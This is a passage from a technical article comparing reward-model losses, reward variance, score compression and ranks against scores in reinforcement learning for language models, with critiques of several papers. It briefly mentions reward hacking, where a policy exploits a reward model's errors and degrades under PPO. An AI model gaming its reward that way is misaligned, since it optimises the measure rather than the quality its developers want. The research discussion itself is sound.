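NDCG and Spearman correlation don't depend on the scale of the scores, so compression alone can't explain the differences in them. ListNet also leads on these measures. The table shows the Spearman correlations on all four datasets:

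| Loss | e-SNLI | Delta-NLI | WinoWhy | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.523 | 0.512 | 0.478 | 0.456 |
| RankNet | 0.689 | 0.674 | 0.634 | 0.612 |
| ApproxNDCG | 0.728 | 0.715 | 0.672 | 0.651 |
| ListNet | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.768 | 0.741 |

Bailleux and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order when there are no ties. For e-SNLI, τ implies pairwise accuracies of 71% for squared error, 78% for RankNet and 82% for ListNet. On a separate sample of 200 candidate sets, the accuracies were 62%, 76% and 87%.

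The NDCG values are hard to interpret without knowing which gains were used. If the labels between 0 and 1 serve as the grades, a random order of five explanations has an average NDCG of about 0.85. The squared-error model's 0.789 would then be worse than random, which doesn't fit its positive Spearman correlation. The researchers may have used steeper gains. If the tiers count as 4 to 0 and the gains are 2^grade − 1, a random order averages 0.72.

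So in this experiment the squared-error model did learn less about quality. But this result may not hold for other reward models, because the training data uses templated explanations. The "fair" explanation for an implication is always "The premise supports the hypothesis", whatever the two sentences are about, so a model can rank it correctly by memorising it, without judging whether it explains anything. In the paper's example from Delta-NLI, even the gold explanation follows a template.

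The four larger models (2.7 to 7 billion parameters) scored a perfect 1.000 on every ranking measure with ListNet. Bailleux and colleagues take this as a sign of good data, yet they call a version of their dataset with perfect scores "too easy". The random overlap between ranges should also make a perfect result impossible, because even a model that recognised every tier would have an average Spearman correlation of about 0.95 with the labels. The larger models were probably tested against the tier order, or on labels that didn't overlap.

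The paper also contains less evidence than its number of tables suggests. For squared error, RankNet and ApproxNDCG, it reports exactly the same NDCG, Spearman correlation and separation ratio for RoBERTa-base as for DeBERTa-v3. Two different models would not agree to three decimal places on nine figures, so the two tables probably contain only one set of baseline results. The paper also reports two NDCG values for RoBERTa-base with ListNet, 0.996 in one table and 0.891 in another. With the lower value, ListNet's lead over ApproxNDCG would be only 0.017.

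Bailleux and colleagues also state in their abstract that pairwise losses are more robust to noisy natural annotations. None of their tables supports this. ListNet beats RankNet on all four datasets, by 0.12 to 0.13 in Spearman correlation. The experiment also couldn't have tested the claim properly, because a random number generator, not human raters, produced the disagreement in the labels.

Squared error doesn't order answers badly on every task. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, for example, it was about as good as a ranking loss at choosing solutions to maths problems.

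### Adding a ranking loss to single-answer scoring

There is a clearer reason why a single-answer loss might learn the order less well. Squared error combines two tasks. For N answers to one prompt, with average score s̄ and average grade ḡ,

Σᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)² = N(s̄ − ḡ)² + Σᵢ [(sᵢ − s̄) − (gᵢ − ḡ)]².

The first term measures the error in the model's overall level for the prompt, and the second measures the error in the differences between answers. In our example, the level accounts for 0.0625 of the total loss of 0.25. If some prompts get much better answers than others, a model can reduce its loss considerably by learning which prompts those are, but this doesn't help with best-of-N selection. A ranking loss ignores the level and trains the model only on the differences.

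This can't explain Bailleux and colleagues' results, because every prompt in their data has the same five tiers and therefore nearly the same average. It is more relevant to document search, where some queries have many good results and others have almost none.

Zhai (2026), in *Beyond Pointwise*, tested a combination of the two kinds of loss for rerankers, which re-sort the documents that a search engine has found. The method, GloP, works as follows:

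- During training, it groups the candidate documents by query and derives every strict pair that their known order implies.
- It computes a score for each document from the model's output tokens and applies RankNet to the pairs. It adds this to the usual cross-entropy loss on the tokens.
- In use, it drops the grouping and the ranking loss, and the model scores each document separately.

GloP therefore takes no longer to run than an ordinary pointwise reranker. Listwise rerankers are much slower, because they read many documents together and write out the ranking step by step.

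Zhai tested GloP with three base models on BEIR, BRIGHT and TREC-DL, three standard search benchmarks. GloP consistently beat its pointwise and listwise counterparts and had the highest average NDCG@10 on each benchmark, ahead of rerankers that write out their reasoning first. Adding the ranking loss to the training of existing rerankers also improved 11 of 12 average results.

*Yuanbao-Reranker* similarly combines the pointwise and minimum-gap losses discussed earlier. Its final 4-billion-parameter model averaged 73.63 across five groups of search benchmarks, compared with 72.68 for its 8-billion-parameter teacher. The improvement can't be attributed to the ranking loss alone, because the training also used new synthetic data and merged several models.

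Both studies measured improvements in ranking order, so neither shows that compressed scores were the problem. Coarse labels can cause compression, though. If two documents are both labeled irrelevant, a pointwise loss doesn't reward the model for scoring them differently, even when one is much closer to being relevant.

Finer labels are another remedy. In *ERank*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker to write whole-number relevance scores instead of choosing between relevant and irrelevant. They report that this made the model significantly better at distinguishing levels of relevance, even though it still judged one document at a time. They then refined it with reinforcement learning, using a reward calculated from the whole list, so like GloP it learned from comparisons among documents but scores each one separately.

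Reimers labeled documents using comparisons to set their order and shared criteria to set the level of their scores. The resulting scores ranked a useful document above a useless one 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the benchmark's original labels. A pointwise loss could learn from labels like these without losing the fine distinctions between documents for the same query.

### Training a policy on compressed scores

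Bailleux and colleagues consider compression a problem mainly because of its effect on reinforcement learning. They used their reward models to train GPT-2 medium, an old language model with 355 million parameters, to write explanations. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the policy in proportion to the difference between each answer's reward and the predicted reward.

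| Reward model | Separation ratio | PPO steps to converge | Quality out of 5 | Explanations with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.089 | Did not converge | 2.9 | 34% |
| Binary preferences | 0.124 | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| ListNet | 0.920 | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

A model trained to imitate explanations, without reinforcement learning, had a quality score of 3.1 and an error rate of 28%. The squared-error rewards therefore produced slightly worse explanations than no reinforcement learning. PPO took 1,800 steps to converge with RankNet rewards and 1,400 with ApproxNDCG rewards. The paper gives no quality scores for those two.

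According to Bailleux and colleagues, small reward differences get lost in the noise of PPO's estimates. The number of steps falls as the separation ratio rises, but the reward models' NDCG rises in exactly the same order. A reward model that ranks explanations more accurately should train a better policy even if its scores are no further apart, so these results can't separate the two causes. The binary reward model is another reason to doubt the explanation, because its separation ratio was barely higher than that of squared error, but the policy trained on it made only about half as many errors.

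It is unclear how the binary loss differed from RankNet. The paper describes the binary loss as implementing the Bradley-Terry model, as does the RankNet formula, yet the two have separation ratios of 0.124 and 0.341. The stated computing requirements suggest that the binary version used fewer of the pairs.

The penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point matters too. Bailleux and colleagues used the same penalty weight, β = 0.1, for all their PPO runs. With this penalty, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. DeBERTa-v3's squared-error scores had a range of 0.094, so the factor for the best explanation is exp(0.94), or about 2.6, times the factor for the worst. With ListNet's range of 0.889, it is more than 7,000 times as large.

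The squared-error policy therefore had little room to improve, even with perfect optimisation. Multiplying its rewards by 9.5, or reducing β to about 0.01, would have given it roughly as much room as the ListNet policy. Bailleux and colleagues don't report trying either. Their stated limit for PPO was 3,000 steps, fewer than the 3,200 that the binary rewards needed, so "did not converge" may only mean that training stopped too early. They also don't say who or what graded the explanations' quality.

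## Does a wider spread of scores make a better training signal?

In Bailleux and colleagues' PPO experiment, wider spread coincided with better ranking, so the experiment couldn't show whether spread itself helps training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) separated the two properties in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* and found evidence that wider spread itself does help.

Reward variance measures how widely a reward model's scores spread over the answers that a given policy tends to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers. Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a reward model scores good essays far above gibberish but scores all good essays alike, its reward variance is low for a policy that writes only good essays.

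### Why low reward variance slows training

The simplest policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. If answer y has probability π(y) and reward r(y), and the policy's average reward is r̄, then raising y's number changes the average reward at the rate

π(y) × (r(y) − r̄).

The gradient is the list of these rates for all answers. The sum of their squares is at most the reward variance, Σ π(y)(r(y) − r̄)², because π(y)² is never larger than π(y). The gradient's norm is therefore at most the standard deviation of the rewards. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, the objective is nearly flat, and no small change to the policy raises the average reward much. An answer with a very different score doesn't help if the policy almost never generates it.

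Training might still speed up after a slow start. Razin and colleagues rule this out by proving that the higher derivatives also shrink when reward variance is low. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times lower, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for both true quality and the reward model's own scores, however accurately the model ranks answers.

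The formula gives only a minimum time, so a high variance doesn't guarantee fast progress. *MMR1* (2025) proves a complementary result, that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient algorithm is at least proportional to the reward variance. But that improvement is in the training reward, which may differ from true quality.

A perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers in the wrong order can train the same policy quickly, as long as it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. Accuracy still matters because a less accurate reward model is usually more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

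### Testing spread separately from accuracy

Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using the reward model ArmoRM as the measure of true quality. They trained five reward models on preference pairs, varying how many of the pairs came from the policy's own answers. A sixth reward model kept the true reward's ordering of answers but had smaller gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variance would measure how well a reward model separates answers, not just the units of its scores.

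| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, 100% policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Trained, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Trained, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

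After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated strongly with reward variance (0.83). The gain correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.28 when accuracy was measured on the policy's answers and −0.51 when it was measured on the dataset's. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. The compressed copy improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of passes, training with an imperfect reward model could beat training with the true reward.

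Among the five trained models, however, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's answers fall together, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. The evidence that spread matters comes mainly from the compressed copy and the true reward. The true reward also had an advantage in longer training, because quality levelled off sooner with the trained reward models and could then fall.

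In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several language models, and the best reward model depended on the language model. The least accurate of the four had the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest gains in its own scores, but not the highest true quality.

### Multiplying every score changes less than it seems

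The simplest way to increase the spread is to multiply every score by the same number. In best-of-N selection this has no effect, because the same answer still scores highest. GRPO cancels it too, since the standard version subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − average)/standard deviation.

The advantage determines how much training raises or lowers an answer's probability. The table applies this formula to the guitar example from the graded-explanation experiment, where two reward models scored the same five answers.

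| Answer | Squared error, score | Squared error, advantage | ListNet, score | ListNet, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 1.42 |
| Good | 0.51 | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Poor | 0.49 | −0.69 | 0.32 | −0.72 |
| Nonsense | 0.48 | −1.54 | 0.13 | −1.41 |

The standard deviation of the ListNet scores is 24 times that of the squared-error scores, but the advantages have the same overall spread. The important difference is between the gold and good explanations, whose advantages are 0.72 apart under ListNet and equal under squared error. Training on the squared-error scores therefore doesn't train the policy to favor the gold explanation over the good one, and best-of-N selection with those scores would have to choose between them at random.

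Even this difference may come from rounding. If the two top squared-error scores were really 0.514 and 0.506, their advantages would be 0.67 apart.

Razin and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average of the other answers' scores but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their results therefore don't show how much a small overall scale would matter in GRPO.

### When the scale does matter

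When rewards are not normalised and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is fixed, compressed scores can do little to improve the policy, as in the PPO runs of Bailleux and colleagues. GRPO largely avoids this problem because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation without changing the penalty.

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this balance while training AI agents. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance. The part of the gradient from the rewards grew with the variance, while the part from the penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed about the same, so updates on low-variance prompts had little to do with the task. Keeping only the prompts with the highest reward variance at each step improved results in planning, maths, web navigation and coding. However, the experiment compared prompts, not reward models with different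 spreads.

If PPO runs without reward normalisation and its predicted reward is 0.05 too high, the prediction exceeds all five squared-error scores, so training makes the gold explanation less likely along with the nonsense. The same error would hardly affect training on the ListNet scores. Optimisers such as Adam adjust the step size when all gradients are small, but they can't remove this kind of error.

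**Noise as large as the gaps.** *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the answer's true quality f plus an error with variance τ². The share of the score variance that reflects quality is then

Var(f)/(Var(f) + τ²).

Suppose the scores in the table are the true qualities and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. Quality then accounts for 25% of the variance in the squared-error scores and 99.5% in the ListNet scores. With squared error, the errors would rank the worst answer above the best about 14% of the time. Multiplying the squared-error scores by 24 would also multiply their errors by 24, so quality would still account for 25% of the variance.

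Some noise comes from rounding. In bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in AI, the next number after 0.5 is about 0.504, so rounding alone can hide much of a 0.01 gap between scores.

Training therefore benefits from a large gap relative to the noise. A wider spread helps if the reward model has learned to distinguish answers it used to confuse, but not if its scores have only been scaled up. Razin and colleagues likewise note that multiplying rewards also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates, and doing so did not change the trends in their preliminary experiments.

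Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback for the same reason. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes that it gives larger advantages to prompts with low reward variance, which is harmful if the small differences are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* tested GRPO without the division, using rewards from a Bradley-Terry model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing the division raised the trained model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and its creative-writing score on another benchmark from 61.1 to 68.1. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference.

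*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar ratio for a grader that marks answers right or wrong but makes mistakes. The average advantage of good answers exceeds that of bad ones by

(1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)/standard deviation of the rewards.

If half the answers are good, the difference is 2 with a perfect grader, 1.6 if both error rates are 10%, and 0 if both are 50%. The rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 in all three cases.

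*ReDit* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it reports faster training after adding random noise to the rewards and attributes the speedup to the link between reward variance and training time. But the noise contains no information about quality and averages out of the gradient, so the objective is as flat as before. Any benefit must have another cause. For instance, when every answer in a group has the same reward, noise gives GRPO a nonzero gradient, and the resulting random updates might help the policy explore.

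### Using ranks instead of scores

If the sizes of the gaps are unreliable, a developer can discard them. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, replace scores with ranks inside each group of answers:

1. A ranking model reads four answers at a time and orders them. An ordinary reward model's scores can also supply the order.
2. The method then moves correct answers above incorrect ones, and shorter correct answers above longer ones. It counts length in blocks of 2,048 tokens, and the original order decides between answers that are still tied.
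3. With R ranks, rank r becomes a reward of (R − r)/(R − 1), so the best answer gets 1 and the worst gets 0.

GRPO then calculates advantages from these rewards. Another version, for tasks with checkable answers, keeps the usual reward of 1 or 0 for correctness and adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for rank. Both versions also limit the penalty for a correct answer to almost nothing, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid correct answers that rank low.

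For five answers, the ranks give advantages of 1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, nearly the same as the ListNet scores did. Ranking the squared-error scores would create a gap of 0.71 between the two answers tied at 0.51, and which one came out ahead would be arbitrary.

Niu and colleagues trained two reasoning models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table shows average accuracy on eight maths benchmarks and two logic benchmarks.

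| Method | 1.5B, maths | 1.5B, logic | 8B, maths | 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 62.9 | 54.3 |
| Best of three other methods | 54.2 | 17.6 | 64.2 | 63.3 |
| Ranks only | 55.5 | 18.8 | 64.1 | 61.9 |
| Correctness plus rank bonus | 55.4 | 24.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

The ranked methods also produced shorter answers than GRPO, but much of their gain in accuracy didn't depend on the quality of the ranking. On four maths benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3% and the full method 38.0%. When the researchers kept correct answers above incorrect ones but otherwise ordered them at random, the average was 37.5%.

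Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong, while ranking the answers always produces a difference between them. Larger groups are less likely to be all correct or all wrong, and when Niu and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt instead of eight, the advantage of ranks disappeared and both methods averaged 55.4%.

Their writing experiments are a cleaner test of ranks against scores because they have no correctness check. Converting scores to ranks, which discards the sizes of the gaps, raised the trained policy's result on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one existing reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Using the new ranking model raised it to 81.3, so a better judge of the answers helped far more than converting scores to ranks.

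In *GOPO*, Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026) use ranks directly as advantages, evenly spaced from 2 for the best answer to −2 for the worst. They trained three language models on summaries and chat, and a GPT-5 judge usually preferred their policies to GRPO's after the same number of steps, with win rates up to about 60%. GOPO also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps. But with eight answers per prompt, the average squared advantage is 1.71 times as large as in GRPO, so training makes larger updates and moves the policy away from its starting point faster. The experiment doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the ranks and how much from the larger updates.

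Replacing scores with ranks can also discard useful information. Suppose one answer scores 0.90 and the other four score 0.11, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.08. GRPO's usual advantages are 2.00, −0.45, −0.48, −0.52 and −0.55, so training favours the one good answer. With ranks, the second answer gets an advantage of 0.71 although it is barely better than the worst.

### Does accuracy predict how good the trained policy will be?

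Recent tests confirm that accuracy alone is a poor predictor of how well a reward model trains a policy. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), six reward models built on the same model family as the policy scored between 59.9 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them using PPO all averaged between 59.5 and 60.4. Other reward models, built on different base models or trained on unfamiliar prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but worse in PPO.

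*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found a similar split. A Bradley-Terry model and two alternatives performed about equally well in best-of-N selection, but under PPO the policies trained with the alternatives soon got worse because of reward hacking.

For generative reward models, *R-Align* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.37 between accuracy on one benchmark and the quality of the trained policies. All the accuracies were between 73% and 76%, and a strong correlation is hard to find in such a narrow range. A measure that also checked the reward model's reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with policy quality.

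In the largest comparison, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. They designed a version of accuracy that doesn't count a mistake if the worse answers all score below the policy's average, because training doesn't normally make such answers more likely. This measure usually predicted the gain in quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative.

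Shang and colleagues also show that a wide spread isn't enough, even if every reward is correct. In one example, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all the rest −1. The policy initially writes the best answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time, so the reward variance is a high 0.54. But the formula for the simplest policy gives a rate of 0.016 for the best answer and 0.284 for the mediocre one, so training pushes the mediocre answer up about 17 times as hard. Once the policy writes almost nothing else, the reward variance is close to zero and progress stalls. Lowering the mediocre answer's reward to −1 makes that reward incorrect, but it lets the policy move straight to the best answer.

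Rewards for a middle tier can have the same effect. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model to follow two instructions at once. They compared a reward of half a point for each instruction followed with a reward of one point only for following both. When one instruction was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only the easier one with the half-point reward but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work well.

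## What noisy and coarse labels change

A partial reward for a middle tier can mislead a policy even when every label is correct. Real labels also contain mistakes, and a scale with few tiers hides differences between answers in the same tier. Both problems can affect a reward model more than the choice of loss does, so a fair comparison of losses has to use the same labels for each.

### Grades and comparisons of the same answers

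For years, differences in data confounded comparisons between regression and Bradley-Terry training, because datasets with grades covered different prompts and answers from datasets with direct comparisons. Researchers could convert grades into pairs, but the Bradley-Terry model then learned from labels collected for another purpose. Poor data could also hide any effect of the loss. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, 70-billion-parameter models trained on any of three older datasets scored at most 60%, while one trained on the newer HelpSteer2 scored above 80%.

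*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) collected both ratings and pairwise preferences for the same answers. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each. Three to five annotators graded each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose the better answer and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

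For each pair, the researchers averaged the three most similar judgements. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these three disagreed widely, and the 22% where the average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.49 in the raw comparisons to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The grades and the comparisons mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in helpfulness grades and the strength of preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

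All the reward models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. "Margin" and "scaled" refer to the margin and weighted versions of the Bradley-Terry loss, which use values of 1, 2 and 3 for the three strengths of preference.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, plain | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margin | 91.5 |
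| Bradley-Terry, scaled | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then plain Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then margin | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch are 0.3 points apart on RewardBench. The benchmark has about 3,000 test pairs, so each score has a standard error of roughly half a point, and this difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose among saved versions of each model, which makes small differences less reliable.

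Using the strength of preference made a larger difference, but only in the scaled loss. Wang and colleagues point out that the margin loss can stay high for pairs the model already orders correctly. If annotators label an answer "much better" and the model scores it 1 point higher, the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They suspect that the margin loss can push the model away from correct predictions. The scaled loss also gives the least weight to slight preferences, where they expect annotators to make the most mistakes.

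The comparison between the two methods isn't perfectly matched. Regression could use the grades from all the prompts, while the Bradley-Terry models had only the filtered pairs. The regression models also trained for two passes through their data, compared with one for the Bradley-Terry models, which overfitted when trained for longer.

The researchers trained the combined model first to predict helpfulness grades and then on the comparisons with the scaled loss, and it scored 93.7. They then moved its weights further in the direction that the second stage had moved them. This raised the score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the leaderboard on 1 October 2024.

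A developer who has only tiered labels shouldn't expect the same gain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the human comparisons in the second stage with pairs derived from the grades, the model scored 92.9, slightly below its starting score of 93.0. The second stage helped only when it used new labels. Reversing the stages, with Bradley-Terry first and regression second, gave 92.2.

Cleaning the labels mattered more than choosing between regression and the best Bradley-Terry loss. Keeping the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely lowered the combined model's score from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all the annotations instead of the three most similar lowered it further, to 92.3.

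### What a RewardBench score means now

A score of 94.1 on RewardBench no longer sets a reward model apart. In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) tested newer models on RewardBench and its harder successor, RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2 also scored 94.1 on the original, with only 4 billion parameters. Its 8-billion-parameter version beat a Themis model of the same size by about one point on RewardBench (94.8 to 93.7) and by eleven points on RewardBench 2 (76.9 to 65.9).

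The test labels also have problems. An earlier Skywork-Reward model, which led the leaderboard before the combined model, still beat it on the hard chat questions by 91.4 to 85.7. Wang and colleagues split these questions by whether people or GPT-4 had supplied the correct answers. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the questions with human answers, but the combined model was 11 to 19 points behind on those with GPT-4 answers. The Skywork training data included GPT-4's judgements, so the older model may have scored higher because it had learned GPT-4's preferences.

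### Does a middle tier help?

Researchers can use program tests to study coarse labels without disagreement between raters. A program that passes 80% of its tests could count as correct, incorrect, or something in between.

*CodeScaler* compared the first two options. The strict option counted only programs that passed every test as positive examples, while the looser one included any program that passed more than 70% of them. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on each kind of label, then used each model for reinforcement learning and for choosing the best of eight programs. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

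| Use and labels | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, strict | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |
| Reinforcement learning, above 70% | 24.20 | 35.04 | 71.09 | 21.44 | 37.94 |
| Best of eight, strict | 41.29 | 36.82 | 80.09 | 13.33 | 42.88 |
| Best of eight, above 70% | 40.84 | 35.88 | 79.64 | 13.28 | 42.41 |

Strict labels have the higher average in both reinforcement learning and best-of-eight selection. In reinforcement learning, the lead comes from MBPP, a set of short, basic problems, and without it the looser labels lead by 0.8 points. In best-of-eight selection, strict labels win on all four benchmarks, but by less than one point on each. The paper's explanation is that programs with high pass rates can contain errors that the tests miss, so labeling them correct adds noise.

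The experiment didn't test a separate middle tier. Suppose three programs pass 100%, 80% and 30% of their tests. Strict labels rank the first above the other two but don't order those two. The looser labels rank the first two above the third but no longer rank the fully correct program above the one that fails 20% of its tests. Three tiers would rank all three programs. The results are therefore evidence against merging partly correct answers with correct ones, but they don't show that a middle tier is useless.

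The quality of the tests seems to matter more than where the boundary lies. *CodeScaler* also compared reward models trained on programs from two datasets, one with verified tests and one with tests written by a language model. Each reward model was then used to train a policy on a shared third set of problems. The average score over LiveCodeBench, CodeContests and CodeForces was 23.7 with verified tests and 21.2 with model-written tests. The two datasets also contained different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole difference.

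The best argument for finer labels is that reward models often fail to spot the mistakes in code that is almost right. Paul and colleagues tested more than 40 reward models on several sets of program pairs. One set, derived from the MBPP problems, uses model-written programs that pass a large share, but not all, of their tests. The table compares this set with two others where the mistakes are easier to spot.

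| Reward model | HumanEvalPack | DebugEval | Partly correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 98.89 | 97.51 | 37.84 |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 99.04 | 97.51 | 43.24 |
| Themis, 8 billion | 98.57 | 97.24 | 62.16 |
| Themis, 14 billion | 98.57 | 97.24 | 72.97 |
| Themis, 32 billion | 99.84 | 98.34 | 89.19 |

The Skywork model did no better than guessing on partly correct code. CodeScaler did hardly better, although it was trained on strict labels that marked every program that failed even one test as negative. Most of those negatives may have been easier to recognise than partly correct programs.

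Paul and colleagues trained the Themis models with a Bradley-Terry loss on more than 350,000 pairs, including programmers' corrections from GitHub and working programs into which a language model had inserted bugs. This training narrowed the gap at 8 billion parameters and nearly closed it at 32 billion. However, the test set has only 37 pairs, and the 8-billion-parameter Themis model got 23 right, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 76%. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 78% on these 37 pairs but only 50% to 68% on the five other correctness sets, so a high score here doesn't guarantee that a model judges code well.

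Themis shows that reward models can learn finer distinctions, but its training pairs don't form tiers, and the researchers didn't test which pairs taught the model to judge partly correct code. Another of their tests suggests that a model can learn a graded ordering from only two tiers. Reward models scored 40 programs for each contest problem, and the researchers compared each model's ranking with the test results. CodeScaler and Themis, both with 8 billion parameters, had correlations of about 0.44 in all three programming languages, compared with 0.37 to 0.39 for Skywork. CodeScaler ranked programs about as well as Themis did, although its training labels only separated correct programs from incorrect ones.

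To settle the question, someone would have to train on the same programs twice, once with two tiers and once with three.

### How one misplaced answer affects each loss

The effect of a wrong label depends on how many other answers share a loss term with the mislabelled one. In the four-answer example, the grades are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the model's scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0. Suppose the scale also has a grade of 3, and a rater mistakenly gives it to d, so that the worst answer is labelled the best. b is still ranked ahead of c for Plackett-Luce, which needs a strict order. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each score.

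| Loss and labels | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, correct | 0 | 0 | 0.25 up | 0 |
| Squared error, d misplaced | 0 | 0 | 0.25 up | 1.50 up |
| Pairwise, correct | 0.57 up | 0 | 0.20 up | 0.77 down |
| Pairwise, d misplaced | 0.43 down | 1.00 down | 0.80 down | 2.23 up |
| Plackett-Luce, correct | 0.42 up | 0.28 up | 0.06 down | 0.64 down |
| Plackett-Luce, d misplaced | 0.21 down | 0.07 down | 0.65 down | 0.92 up |

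The labeling mistake raises the squared-error loss from 0.06 to 2.31, the pairwise loss from 1.43 to 4.93 and the Plackett-Luce loss from 1.70 to 3.48. These losses use different units, so the pattern of their gradients is more informative than the size of the increases.

With squared error, only d gets a wrong push, but that push grows with the size of the mistake, so one very wrong grade can have a large effect.

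In the pairwise loss, the mistake reverses three of the five pairs. Reversing a pair always changes the push on each of its answers by 1, because σ(gap) + σ(−gap) = 1. The push on a, b and c falls by 1 each, and the push on d rises by 3. Training now lowers the scores of three answers that the rater graded correctly.

Plackett-Luce also lowers the other answers' scores, but by less. Answer d is chosen first and then removed from the list, so the remaining choices among a, b and c are still correct.

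This protection disappears when a good answer is ranked last. If the recorded order is b, c, d, a, then a loses every choice, and Plackett-Luce pushes it down by 2.20. The pairwise loss treats the two kinds of mistake more evenly, pushing a down by 2.43 here and d up by 2.23 in the other case.

Coarse tiers offer some protection against small mistakes. A rater who can't tell whether b or c is better can put them in the same tier, whereas a strict ranking would force a guess. A loss that ignores ties then won't train the model on a false order for that pair.

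### Training against the worst possible ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, changed the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for wrong rankings. They assume that a share ρ of the probability assigned to the recorded ranking might belong to other rankings, and they train against the most damaging possibility:

L = (1 − ρ) × loss of the recorded order + ρ × loss of the worst order.

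Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order is always the answers sorted from lowest current score to highest, so a computer can find it by sorting, without checking every possible ranking.

In the example, the recorded order a, b, c, d has a loss of 1.70 and the worst order, d, c, b, a, has a loss of 5.82. With ρ = 0.05, the corrected loss is

0.95 × 1.70 + 0.05 × 5.82 = 1.91.

The corrected loss is lowest when the scores are about 3.4 times their current size, whereas the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss has no finite optimum. For two answers that the model already orders correctly, the correction is the same as using a soft label of 1 − ρ.

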